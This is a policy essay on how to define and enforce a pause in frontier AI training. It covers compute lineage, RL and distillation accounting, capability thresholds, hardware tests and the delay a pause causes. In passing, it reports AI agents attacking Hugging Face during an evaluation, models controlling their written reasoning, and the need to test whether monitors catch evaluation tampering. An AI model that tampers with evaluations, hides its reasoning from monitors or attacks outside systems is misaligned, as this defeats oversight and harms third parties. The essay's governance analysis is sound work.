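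To prevent this, a rule has to add up compute along the model's lineage, the chain of checkpoints its weights descend from. California's definition counts both stages when one developer carries them out. It probably also counts both when a second company takes over, because the original run is included, but a lawyer could dispute how the wording applies. Under the European guidelines, the second company would narrowly avoid a provider's duties, because its stage uses exactly a third as much compute as the first and the duties apply only above a third.

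Merging models makes it harder to add up their training. The K2 team trained five specialists from a common base and combined their weights. If inspectors added up only the longest chain of training, they would count the base and one specialist and miss the other four. They should count the base once and add the training of all five specialists. To do this, they need a record of every checkpoint's parents, including the parents of models that the company never released.

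### RL attempts, synthetic data and distillation

The 6 × parameters × tokens estimate can leave out much of the compute used in RL. A model first makes many attempts at a task and may then be trained on only some of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 10¹² active parameters that generates 10¹³ tokens of attempts would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it is then trained on a tenth of those tokens, that takes another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that counted only this second step would leave out 77% of the total. The compute used for RL attempts should therefore count, including for failed ones, because the model could not have learned without them.

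RL generation is hard to tell apart from ordinary use, however. In *What I've been thinking about this weekend*, the podcaster Dwarkesh notes that RL generation and inference look like very similar workloads. The main difference is that models currently learn only from RL generation. He imagines a customer hiring an AI for a month-long trial and then sending a report card to the company that made it. If the company trained on that month's work, the compute used to serve the customer would become part of training after the fact. A workable rule would count generated text as part of training once a developer trains on it, whatever its original purpose, along with any rejected attempts from the same training job.

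The computing used to generate synthetic data should also count, for a similar reason. Writing 10¹³ tokens with a model of 10¹² active parameters takes another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer could do this during a pause and have the data ready when it ends. If several models learn from the same data, the full amount should count toward each. Otherwise a company could lower the amount counted toward each model by also training a few small models on the data. This rule overstates the company's total computing, but not the computing that went into each model. Westover and Sheffield would accept that error, since they prefer a rule that catches some harmless work to one that misses work that speeds up AI progress.

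Distillation raises the question of whether the teacher's training should count too. Suppose the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model above generates 5 × 10¹² tokens to train a student with 10¹¹ active parameters. Generating the tokens takes 10²⁵ FLOP and training the student takes 3 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁵. This is far below the American thresholds, although the student may inherit much of the teacher's ability. If the teacher's training counts, the student exceeds the thresholds, but so does any small model trained on a frontier model's outputs, even one built to sort email.

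For a pause at the frontier, it makes more sense to test the student's abilities than to count the teacher's training. A weaker, cheaper copy of an existing model doesn't advance the frontier, though it can help a competitor catch up. ChinaTalk describes distillation as only one way for Chinese companies to follow American ones. They can also copy efficiency gains that others have already proved, or train on the same RL environments, and counting distillation would not affect either route.

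### Capability as the limit

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, which is what people are worried about. It covers a small model that is unusually capable but not a large one that performs poorly. But before a training run starts, inspectors have no model to test, so they have to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. During the run they can test checkpoints, and afterwards they can test the finished model, preferably with the tools and prompts that bring out its best performance.

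Perplexity may be simpler to measure. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when its models' log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If a limit were set just above that range, staff could check a run against it every day. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

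As a limit on total capability, though, perplexity can put models in the wrong order. According to IT之家, Kaplan compared OpenAI's pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. As Pachocki acknowledges, reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

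An outsider would also find the measurement hard to repeat. OpenAI uses held-out text from its internal codebase, and other developers have their own data and split text into tokens differently. thezvi considers such differences an obstacle to comparing companies or regulating them with one number. thezvi also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out dataset is small.

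Kaplan would instead combine benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. This combination is harder to game than a single score, but someone has to decide what happens when the measures disagree. The developer could also choose weak tests or make little effort to bring out the model's abilities, so the inspectors should run the tests themselves.

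### When training starts and a pause ends

A definition could date the start of training from when managers reserve the chips, when engineers launch the job, or when the training procedure first adjusts the weights. The first adjustment is the clearest because the logs record its time. If a developer starts a small experiment and later extends it into a frontier run, the whole run should count from the experiment's first adjustment, and the developer should have to stop as soon as it plans to exceed the limit.

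Existing laws also apply before a model reaches the compute threshold. California's law covers a developer that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and it counts the compute the developer intends to use. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the recitals, developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. A pause could require the same kind of notice before a run starts.

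A pause that ends on a fixed date is easy to check, but the date may arrive before the safety work is finished. Ending the pause when a condition is met, such as reaching a milestone, fits the purpose better but can be much harder to judge. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. According to International Business Times, Reuters found that the proposal didn't specify the milestone or how to measure it.

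In a later statement, OpenAI said it wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts that more capable base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Readable reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a monitorability condition has been met. A better test would measure how often monitors catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with an evaluation, with the required rate set before the pause begins.

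Who applies the test matters as much as the test itself. If the developer decides, it can end the pause when waiting becomes expensive. An outside evaluator has less reason to do so but needs enough access to reach an independent judgement. A regulator can also impose penalties. thezvi doubts that required safety reports would restrain a company determined to game them, and says Anthropic has written a framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own policy. Whoever decides should publish its reasons, and the developer should notify the regulator and the public before training resumes. After OpenAI's September pause, the public learned of the restart 22 days late.

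### Speed limits instead of a complete stop

The idea of limiting the rate of progress predates the recent essays. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading projects could agree to cap the yearly growth in frontier capability. A cap would let development continue, but it would require a measure of capability that rises evenly enough for people to agree on what counts as a year's growth.

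Amodei's November essay instead limits how soon a developer can use a new model to build the next one. He is concerned about full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system creates its successor without human involvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days after a developer produces a much more capable model. During the wait, the developer could not use the model to advance later frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days. According to UA.News, Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

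A simple calculation gives a sense of the effect. During a wait of *W* days, researchers continue with the old model. If the new one would make their work *s* times as fast, they could have done the same work in *W/s* days, so the wait costs them:

delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets research back 30 days and a 14-day wait sets it back fewer than five. If the model makes research three times as fast, the 90-day wait sets it back 60 days. The limit therefore has more effect as AI contributes more to research, which suits Amodei's purpose. These figures apply if research speed is the only constraint, but in practice a shortage of chips would reduce the delay.

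Whether the wait is triggered depends on what counts as "much more capable". A developer could produce a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and never trigger it. As with the split run, the solution is to compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait, so that small gains are counted together.

Amodei also proposes limiting the frontier itself. He considered capping the compute that companies use to improve capabilities but prefers, as the Associated Press quotes him, "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching safety improvements. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Diario TI notes that the essay gives no values for them, so nobody can yet calculate how much the rule would slow a company down. The rule would amount to a pause for a developer that reaches a threshold before its safety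 work is ready.

OpenAI's proposal of the same day has a similar structure, with "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations, and concedes that applying them will take some judgement. UA.News points out that the company doesn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Amodei's plan is more specific on both points: regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.

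Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour a milder response, though they are unsure whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Governments would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and companies that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Other critics think speed limits are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban avoids the question of when to resume, but legislators would still need a capability test to decide which systems it covers.

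### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative clause combines a compute threshold with a capability limit. It doesn't come from any existing agreement, and the parties would fill in the brackets.

> 1. From 1 March, the developer will not start or continue covered training.
> 2. Covered training is any process that changes a model's weights and that the developer expects to (a) bring the model's lineage compute above 10²⁶ operations or (b) produce a model that scores higher on [named tests] than the developer's best model as of 1 March.
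> 3. Lineage compute includes all compute used, by any company, to train the model and its ancestors and to generate RL attempts and synthetic training data. Shared ancestors count once.
> 4. The developer may update a model finished before 1 March if the updates use no more than 1% of its lineage compute in total and the model stays within limit 2(b).
> 5. If training passes a limit unexpectedly, the developer will stop it within 24 hours, not use the resulting weights, and inform [outside evaluator].
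> 6. The pause lasts until at least 1 June and ends only when [outside evaluator] confirms in writing that the developer has met [stated safety conditions]. The developer will inform the regulator and the public seven days before resuming.

The table compares this clause with a simple promise not to train "Model 8".

| Activity during the pause | Named-run pause | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|
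| Training "Model 7.9" with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Training it in stages of 0.9 and 0.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Allowed | Prohibited from the start if the developer plans both stages; otherwise the second stage is prohibited |
| Using RL to make an old base model the company's best | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Distilling an existing model into a weaker, cheaper one | Allowed | Allowed below the compute limit |
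| Making a small safety repair to a released model | Allowed | Allowed up to the 1% limit |
| Running small experiments to improve the design of Model 8 | Allowed | Allowed if they stay within both limits |

The clause covers far more than the named-run pause, but it is harder to check. Inspectors would need the lineage of every large model, access to run the tests, and the developer's forecasts, whereas for the named-run pause they only look for one project. The word "expects" is the weakest part, because a company could avoid writing down an inconvenient forecast. The parties could require a written prediction before any run above, say, 10²⁴ FLOP and compare it with the result. One bad forecast may be an honest mistake, but a company whose models repeatedly turn out better than it predicted should lose the right to rely on its own forecasts.

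## Which preparatory work is compatible with a pause

The illustrative clause would stop a developer from training a new frontier model. The developer could still build a data centre for that model, run 100,000 new chips at full load and try out small versions of the design. Some of this work is harmless during a pause and some could make the pause pointless, and three tests help to tell them apart.

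An activity passes the letter test if it is not the one the developer promised to stop. Pouring concrete passes because it is not training. An activity passes the purpose test if it would not defeat the reason for the pause, and the reversibility test if the developer could keep its results out of the later training run. The developer can delete a model's weights or leave a building without power, but researchers who have found a better way to set the learning rate will still know it.

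Whether preparatory work passes the purpose test depends on the kind of pause. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was a repair pause, meant to fix the company's security, and preparing for the next run did not undermine that goal. Amodei's is closer to a delay pause, because he wants capabilities to grow more slowly while safety work catches up. In a delay pause, anything that makes the next run earlier or more productive uses up some of the time gained. Some researchers want governments to agree on a ban lasting years. That raises a further concern about breakout time, which is how long a country would need to train a forbidden model if it abandoned the agreement.

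### Construction and chips

Building a data centre and connecting it to the grid pass the letter test under any definition of a pause that covers only training. They also pass the purpose test in a repair pause, and the repair may require new facilities, such as Anthropic's restricted clusters.

Construction is compatible with a delay pause unless the next training run has to wait for the new building. In that case, halting construction would delay the run, but a developer that sends its builders home for six weeks may lose much more than six weeks, because it has to get the crews and equipment back. Starting the six-week count on the day the building is ready would also delay the run, without that extra loss.

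Chips are easier to put to other uses. A developer can serve customers with them, rent them out or leave them switched off. It could also install them without the fast network that connects them. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so chips on slow cables can be used for inference but not to train a large model efficiently. The developer would have to install and test the fast network after the pause, which would lengthen the delay.

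Over several years, the existence of the chips matters more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if countries got rid of their AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against requiring this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can monitor the chips. Under their draft, owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. Governments would update a register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip.

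### What hardware tests do

Hardware testing is the hardest case, because a good test can look almost exactly like training. A cluster consists of nodes, servers that often hold eight AI chips each. Engineers usually start by testing a node alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 2 to 2.5 hour test that every new or repaired node must pass. The test stresses the AI chips, the ordinary processor and the connections between them.

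Many of the test programs are simple. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a set that runs every week on a cluster built by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One program checks each byte of a chip's memory. Another fills the memory and multiplies large tables of numbers to reveal faulty arithmetic. A third stress-tests the storage.

Network tests check whether the chips can exchange data fast enough. *MegaScale* (2024), from ByteDance, describes several. A loopback test sends data between a node's network cards and its own memory and chips to find slow links inside the machine. In an all-to-all test, every chip in a node sends data to every other chip. In an all-reduce test, neighbouring nodes add up numbers held on all their chips and give each chip the total. Training runs use the same operation to combine the chips' proposed adjustments to the weights.

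Burn-in tests find ordinary mistakes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that when the Allen Institute for AI prepared the clusters for an earlier open model, burn-in exposed badly seated cables and nodes that the communication software had put in the wrong order. New chips can also be faulty on arrival. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that many training jobs on a recently introduced type of chip failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computation had begun, so the engineers began testing every node before giving it a job.

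### Why large clusters need them

One faulty node can stop or slow thousands of working ones because the chips synchronize at every step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or roughly one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Automatic recovery still allowed Meta to spend more than 90% of the time on productive training.

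If faults occur independently, a cluster six times as large should fail six times as often, or about every half hour. Meta's later estimate, in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), is a failure every 18 minutes at that size. If restarting takes 10 of those minutes, 8 remain for training, or 44% of the time. Faulty calculation by the chips used to be the main cause of interruptions in Meta's runs, but isolating faulty chips more quickly helped reduce its share to 7.4% in a later run on about 32,000 chips.

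But standard tests miss some problems. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes "grey nodes" at Amazon, which pass burn-in but run slowly in real work. For example, a chip that heats up from 50°C to 77°C may cut its clock speed by more than a quarter to prevent damage. If a network card fails, the software may silently send the data through another card, so the node still passes a basic connection test but every training step takes longer. Amazon therefore also tests nodes with small workloads that imitate the calculation and communication of a real run.

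Developers have a good engineering reason to make their tests longer and more like training, which makes a pause harder to define. Separating tests by scale helps. A company that serves customers needs working chips and racks, but it seldom needs 100,000 chips to compute a sum together. Tests of single nodes and racks are therefore useful for almost any purpose, while a test of the whole network is mainly preparation for a very large training run.

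### When a test becomes training

Some tests do train a model to find silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes a test for newly installed nodes that trains a small language model and compares the outputs with values calculated in advance. Meta's engineers use a similar method, removing every source of randomness so that healthy machines produce identical checkpoints after the same number of steps, then looking for the machine whose checkpoint differs. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven machines, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days.

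These checks fail the letter test if the pause covers all training. The MIRI draft, for instance, defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". But they easily pass the other two tests, because the engineers already know the correct result. If the machine is healthy, they learn nothing new about how to build a model, and they have no use for the weights after comparing them.

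The first job on a new cluster can be training a model that the developer keeps. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes models whose training started on a cluster that had not yet entered regular service. Pretraining took 36 days for the model with 2 billion weights and 49 days for the one with 7 billion. The work no doubt exposed many hardware faults, but the team kept the models, so for the purposes of a pause it was training. A less scrupulous developer could describe the first weeks of such a run as burn-in testing.

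A sensible rule is to count a test as training if the developer could use what the model learned, regardless of what the engineers call the test. Whether the developer could use it depends on the data, the design of the test and what happens to the weights afterwards.

### Three days on 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer tests 100,000 new chips by training a throwaway model across all of them for three days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and reaches 40% of that speed. Three days are 259,200 seconds, so the test uses:

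100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 259,200 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about five times the pretraining compute of the largest K2 model. It equals the EU's threshold for systemic risk and is a tenth of the limit in the illustrative clause. The cluster would reach the clause's limit in 29 days. The MIRI draft would ban any single training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which the cluster would pass in seven hours.

Total compute alone is a poor measure of what the developer gains. Suppose that the engineers instead tested each eight-chip node separately for 2.5 hours by training a tiny model on it. This would produce 12,500 models, each trained with about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The cluster as a whole would use 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but no model would have received enough training to interest anyone. A single model trained across the whole cluster for the same 2.5 hours would receive 12,500 times as much compute as each tiny model,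 and it could be the start of something useful.

If the three-day test used real data and the design of the next frontier model, it would give the developer a checkpoint to continue from after the pause, saving three days of the real run. Perhaps more importantly, the developer would learn whether the design trains smoothly at full scale, which it could otherwise only predict from small experiments.

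### Safeguards for a hardware test

The most effective safeguard is to train on meaningless data, such as random tokens. The chips still perform the same kinds of calculation and exchange as much data, but the model can't learn anything useful about language. The developer can't learn much about the model's design either, because a learning rate that works well on noise may be useless on text. Engineers can still find faulty chips by comparing their outputs with correct ones calculated in advance.

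Random data makes the test less realistic. In many large models, each token passes through only a few specialised parts, called experts, and the choice of experts depends on the text. Liu and colleagues warn that a weak node may cause trouble only under particular patterns of traffic between experts. A developer that needs realistic patterns could use old public text and the design of a model it has already released, and would learn little new from doing so.

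A time cap limits how much training any one model receives. Six hours of training on the example cluster takes about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the limit in the MIRI draft. Six hours may be too short to find chips that weaken under prolonged heat, but the developer could run twelve six-hour jobs in a row, each starting from new random weights. This would keep the chips hot for three days, apart from short breaks, without training any model for more than six hours.

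The developer should also delete the weights, every backup, and the saved settings of the training procedure. Meta's test compares checkpoints from different machines, so deletion has to wait until the engineers have finished testing. Deletion matters little after training on random tokens, but a good deal after training on text. Staff would still know what they learned from watching the run, so deleting the weights is a poor substitute for training on meaningless data.

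The parties to the illustrative clause could add a paragraph like this:

> 7. The developer may train throwaway models to test hardware if it uses only random tokens, starts every job from new random weights and stops each job within six hours. It will delete all resulting weights within seven days and give [outside evaluator] the code, the data and the records of deletion.

Even this leaves the developer better prepared, because its engineers will have replaced weak chips, repaired the network and improved the software. Salpekar and colleagues, for example, built software that lets most of a cluster continue training while one part restarts. At around 100,000 chips, it raised the share of time spent on productive training from 44% to 80%. A run that needs 40 days of uninterrupted computing would take 91 days at 44% and 50 days at 80%. A developer that perfected such software during a six-week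 pause could therefore make up almost all of the lost time. A delay pause can reasonably allow tests that find broken parts but restrict full-scale rehearsals.

### Collecting and generating data

Data work usually passes the letter test, because collecting documents and writing new practice tasks for RL don't change any weights. It is also fairly reversible, although the staff would still remember which sources and filters worked best. The developer can lock a dataset away or agree not to use anything it collected during the pause, and an auditor could compare the dates of the files with the data that goes into the next run.

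Synthetic data is harder to allow because an existing model has to write it. If the developer declared a repair pause because that model behaves badly, training on its text might give the next model the same fault. The developer should then wait to generate the data until it understands the problem. In a delay pause, a developer that uses its idle chips to generate synthetic data is doing some of the next run's work early, and the illustrative clause doesn't prevent that.

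The MIRI draft counts data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. For any run above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors could examine the training data before the run began. These rules would give inspectors a chance to keep data prepared in advance out of a large run, but they wouldn't stop anyone from preparing it.

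### Small experiments and algorithm research

A small experiment trains a model, so it complies with the letter of a pause only if the pause exempts training below a certain size or covers only a particular run. The developer runs the experiment to learn something, such as which of two designs learns faster, and keeps that knowledge even if it deletes the model.

Capping the compute for each experiment does little to limit the total. On the example cluster, an experiment of 10²² FLOP takes just over four minutes, so the developer could run about 345 of them a day. In a delay pause, a cap on the total compute for these experiments would make more sense. In a repair pause, the number of experiments matters less than where they run and whether they could repeat the fault.

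Algorithm research looks for ways to get more capability from the same compute, and some of it needs only a whiteboard. It passes the letter test of a training pause but completely fails the reversibility test. It does little harm in a repair pause but works directly against the purpose of a delay pause. Forbidding it would mean telling researchers what they may think about, and enforcing such a rule is much harder than counting chips. Amodei's pause allows smaller-scale research to continue despite this drawback.

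The subject of the research matters too. Work on a model that reads medical scans may not help build the next frontier model, and the MIRI draft encourages research on such specific applications. The draft would restrict a better general training algorithm even if its inventors meant it for medicine.

### Safety training and evaluation

Safety training is often the reason for a pause, but it can violate the letter of the pause because it changes a frontier model's weights. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that a developer stop fine-tuning a model that has shown dangerous capabilities, including by RL from human feedback (in which people's ratings guide the training). It also recommends fine-tuning and human feedback as ways to make the same model safer during the pause. These recommendations are compatible only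 if someone distinguishes safety training from other training by its purpose. An outside evaluator could do this by approving the aim beforehand and testing afterwards whether the model has become more capable.

Evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, and it is almost always welcome in a delay pause. In a repair pause, however, it can be the most dangerous activity. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the company's September pause covered evaluation as well as training. Running more tests before a developer has repaired its testing environment may cause another incident. Evaluators may also succeed in bringing out the harmful abilities they test for. Alaga and Schuett compare some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

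### Verdicts by activity

The table applies the tests to a pause on training frontier models. The last three columns give the verdict for each purpose.

| Activity | Passes the letter test? | Can the developer withhold the results? | Repair pause | Delay pause | Ban lasting years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Construction and power** | Yes | Partly, by leaving the building empty | Compatible | Compatible unless the run was waiting for the building | Compatible with monitoring |
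| **Buying and installing chips** | Yes | Partly, by switching them off or using slow cables | Compatible | Compatible unless the run was waiting for the chips | Compatible with monitoring and perhaps a cap |
| **Testing nodes and racks** | Yes, unless the pause covers even tiny models | Yes, except for the repairs | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| **Training a throwaway model on the whole cluster** | Depends on the size limit | Weights yes, engineering lessons no | Compatible with safeguards | Only short tests with safeguards | Only with special permission |
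| **Collecting or generating data** | Usually | Mostly | Compatible, unless a faulty model writes the data | Compatible only if the next run can't use the data | Subject to approval |
| **Small experiments** | Depends on the size limit | Weights yes, findings no | Compatible if they can't repeat the fault | Compatible within a total budget | Mostly incompatible if they improve general models |
| **Algorithm research** | Yes | No | Compatible | Works against the pause | Incompatible if it improves general models |
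| **Safety training** | Often not | Partly | Compatible, and often necessary | Compatible if capability stays level | Compatible with oversight |
| **Evaluation** | Yes | Mostly | Only once the test environment is secure | Compatible | Compatible with oversight |

A company can have more than one reason for a pause. Anthropic, for example, wanted both to protect its weights and to gain time for safety work. If those reasons lead to different verdicts on a piece of preparatory work, the stricter verdict should apply, unless the company says plainly that it is giving up part of one aim for the other.

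### What the proposed pauses would stop

People who have written detailed proposals disagree about what to stop, largely because they worry about different things. Alaga and Schuett propose a repair pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones, and restrict access to similar models it had already released. Other developers would do the same with their own similar models, since these might have the same dangerous capabilities. All of them would stop publishing related research, so that nobody else could quickly build a comparable model. Alaga and Schuett suggest, with less certainty, that the developers should also stop doing the research. They leave open what counts as "similar" or "related".

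Their list doesn't include construction or buying chips, and they relay advice that developers should plan how to use the idle chips for other projects. This approach suits a pause that may be short and depends on companies' cooperation, but the omission would be a serious gap in a pause meant to slow the whole field.

The MIRI draft goes much further because it aims to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and it treats some earlier steps towards superintelligence as dangerous too. Besides the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, it would forbid using more than 10²³ FLOP to train older models further. Other runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. To explain how the lowest limit would affect hobbyists, the draft notes that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach it.

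The draft also restricts research, though Scher and colleagues admit that doing so is "normally a bad idea". They argue that a limit on compute alone would soon stop working, because the compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The draft restricts research on better AI chips too, partly because more efficient chips would reduce a secret data centre's electricity use and make it easier to hide.

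Chip factories, by contrast, could keep working as long as inspectors tracked their output. The treaty's governing council could cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips for a quick breakout from the treaty. The drafters would also let officials exempt work such as safety evaluations and medical technology, even from the main training limit. These measures are proportionate if the drafters' fears about superintelligence are right, but if dangerous capabilities are much further away than they think, the restrictions on research would do a lot of harm for little benefit.

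*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training above a compute threshold. It targets compute because compute is measurable and regulators can act on it before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of finished models may miss unknown dangers. The proposed tools include limits built into chips, licences to operate them, a worldwide register, and controls on exports and production. Research on algorithms would not be restricted. Instead, an expert panel would lower the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. The threshold would therefore always lag behind advances in algorithms.

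Other proposals would stop hardware production without restricting training. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on producing new AI chips. They reason that the world may not yet have built the hardware that dangerous AI requires, and that rival states could easily check whether a few dozen advanced factories had stopped production. They think a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research, if governments acted early enough. The longer governments wait, the more existing chips the moratorium would leave in use.

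A data-centre moratorium forbids new buildings rather than new chips. Its supporters often have reasons other than AI safety, such as electricity prices, water use and noise. Senator Sanders, who called for a national moratorium in December 2025, also wanted to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Such a moratorium would slow the growth of computing capacity over several years, at least in the places that adopted it. But a company could comply and still start a frontier training run the same day in a data centre it already owned. It could also replace old chips there with faster ones, unless the rules forbade that.

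| Proposal | Training | Research | Chips and construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alaga and Schuett** | Stops for the dangerous model and similar ones | Publication stops; perhaps the research too | Not on the list |
| **Scher and colleagues** | Stops above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of older models | Stops or continues under supervision if it advances general AI or makes evasion easier | Continue under monitoring, with a possible cap on chips |
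| **Al Ramiah and colleagues** | Stops above a threshold that experts revise | Not among the listed controls | Tracking, export controls and production limits |
| **Chip moratorium in Barnett and colleagues** | Continues on existing chips | Restrictions optional | Production of AI chips stops |
| **Data-centre moratorium** | Continues | Continues | New data centres stop |

Whether the three-day hardware test would be allowed depends on which of these proposals is in force. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would probably allow it, because a model trained on random tokens has no dangerous capabilities. Under the MIRI draft, the developer would need an exemption or would have to divide the test into much smaller jobs. A limit built into the chips might count operations regardless of the data, in which case the developer would need a licence even though the test would not produce a useful model. Under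 either moratorium, the developer could run the test on chips it already had, and then train the real model on them.

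## Whether continued preparation cancels the delay

Suppose a developer pauses training from 1 January to 12 February but keeps testing the chips for its next run. The tests need another four weeks, so even without the pause the run could not have started before 29 January. It starts when the pause ends on 12 February, so the six-week pause delays the run by only two weeks.

### The slowest input

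A run can start when the last of its inputs is ready, whether that is the chips, the power supply, the data or the design. If *E* is the date when the pause ends and *R* is the date when the run would otherwise have been ready, then:

delay = max(0, *E* − *R*)

A pause that allows preparation to continue causes no delay if it ends before the run could have started. If the tests needed eight weeks, the run would not have been ready until 26 February, so a pause that ended on 12 February would not have delayed it.

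The formula assumes that preparation continues at its normal speed. If the developer also stopped testing for six weeks, it would still need four weeks of tests after 12 February. The run would start on 12 March, the full six weeks late. A pause can also make preparation faster or slower. If *R′* is the date when preparation actually finishes, the formula becomes:

delay = max(*E*, *R′*) − *R*

In the eight-week case, engineers with no training run to look after might finish the tests early, and the next run would start on 12 February, two weeks sooner than without the pause. But if the developer moves some of those engineers to security work and the tests take ten weeks, the next run would start on 12 March, two weeks later than without the pause, even though the pause ended a month before. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees to safety projects could therefore delay its next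 model even if the company's chips weren't ready in November.

Outsiders rarely know *R*, and the developer may not know it either, because construction often runs late. The Week's *Data centers* lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, limits on grid connections, and slow permits among the causes. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may materialise in the near term, and a warning that AI companies could end up with more chips than they have room to run. According to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*, at least 47 large American projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. These figures cover the whole industry, including many inexperienced builders, so they don't show that any particular training run is late, but they make it plausible that a company could announce a pause while it waits for a building.

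Uncertainty about *R* can also increase the expected delay. Suppose the run is equally likely to be ready in four weeks or in eight. A six-week pause delays it by two weeks in the first case and not at all in the second, so the expected delay is one week, even though the average time to readiness is six weeks.

### How much an overhang adds

The scheduling formula gives the delay to one run. It leaves out how much the overhang improves that run. Two kinds of growth are easiest to estimate: growth in usable compute, and growth in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from the same compute. The product of the two is called effective compute. If usable compute grows by a factor *c* each year and efficiency by a factor *a*, then over a pause of *t* years effective compute grows by a factor of:

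(*c* × *a*)ᵗ

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and Scher and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about threefold. At those rates, six weeks adds about 20% to usable compute and about 14% to efficiency, which together raise effective compute by about 37%. Over a full year, effective compute grows by a factor of about 15.

The result changes a good deal if construction or research stops too:

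| What continues during the pause | Growth in six weeks | Growth in a year | Lasting delay from a six-week pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Construction and research** | 37% | 15-fold | None |
| **Research only** | 14% | 3-fold | 25 days |
| **Construction only** | 20% | 5-fold | 17 days |
| **Neither** | None | None | 42 days |

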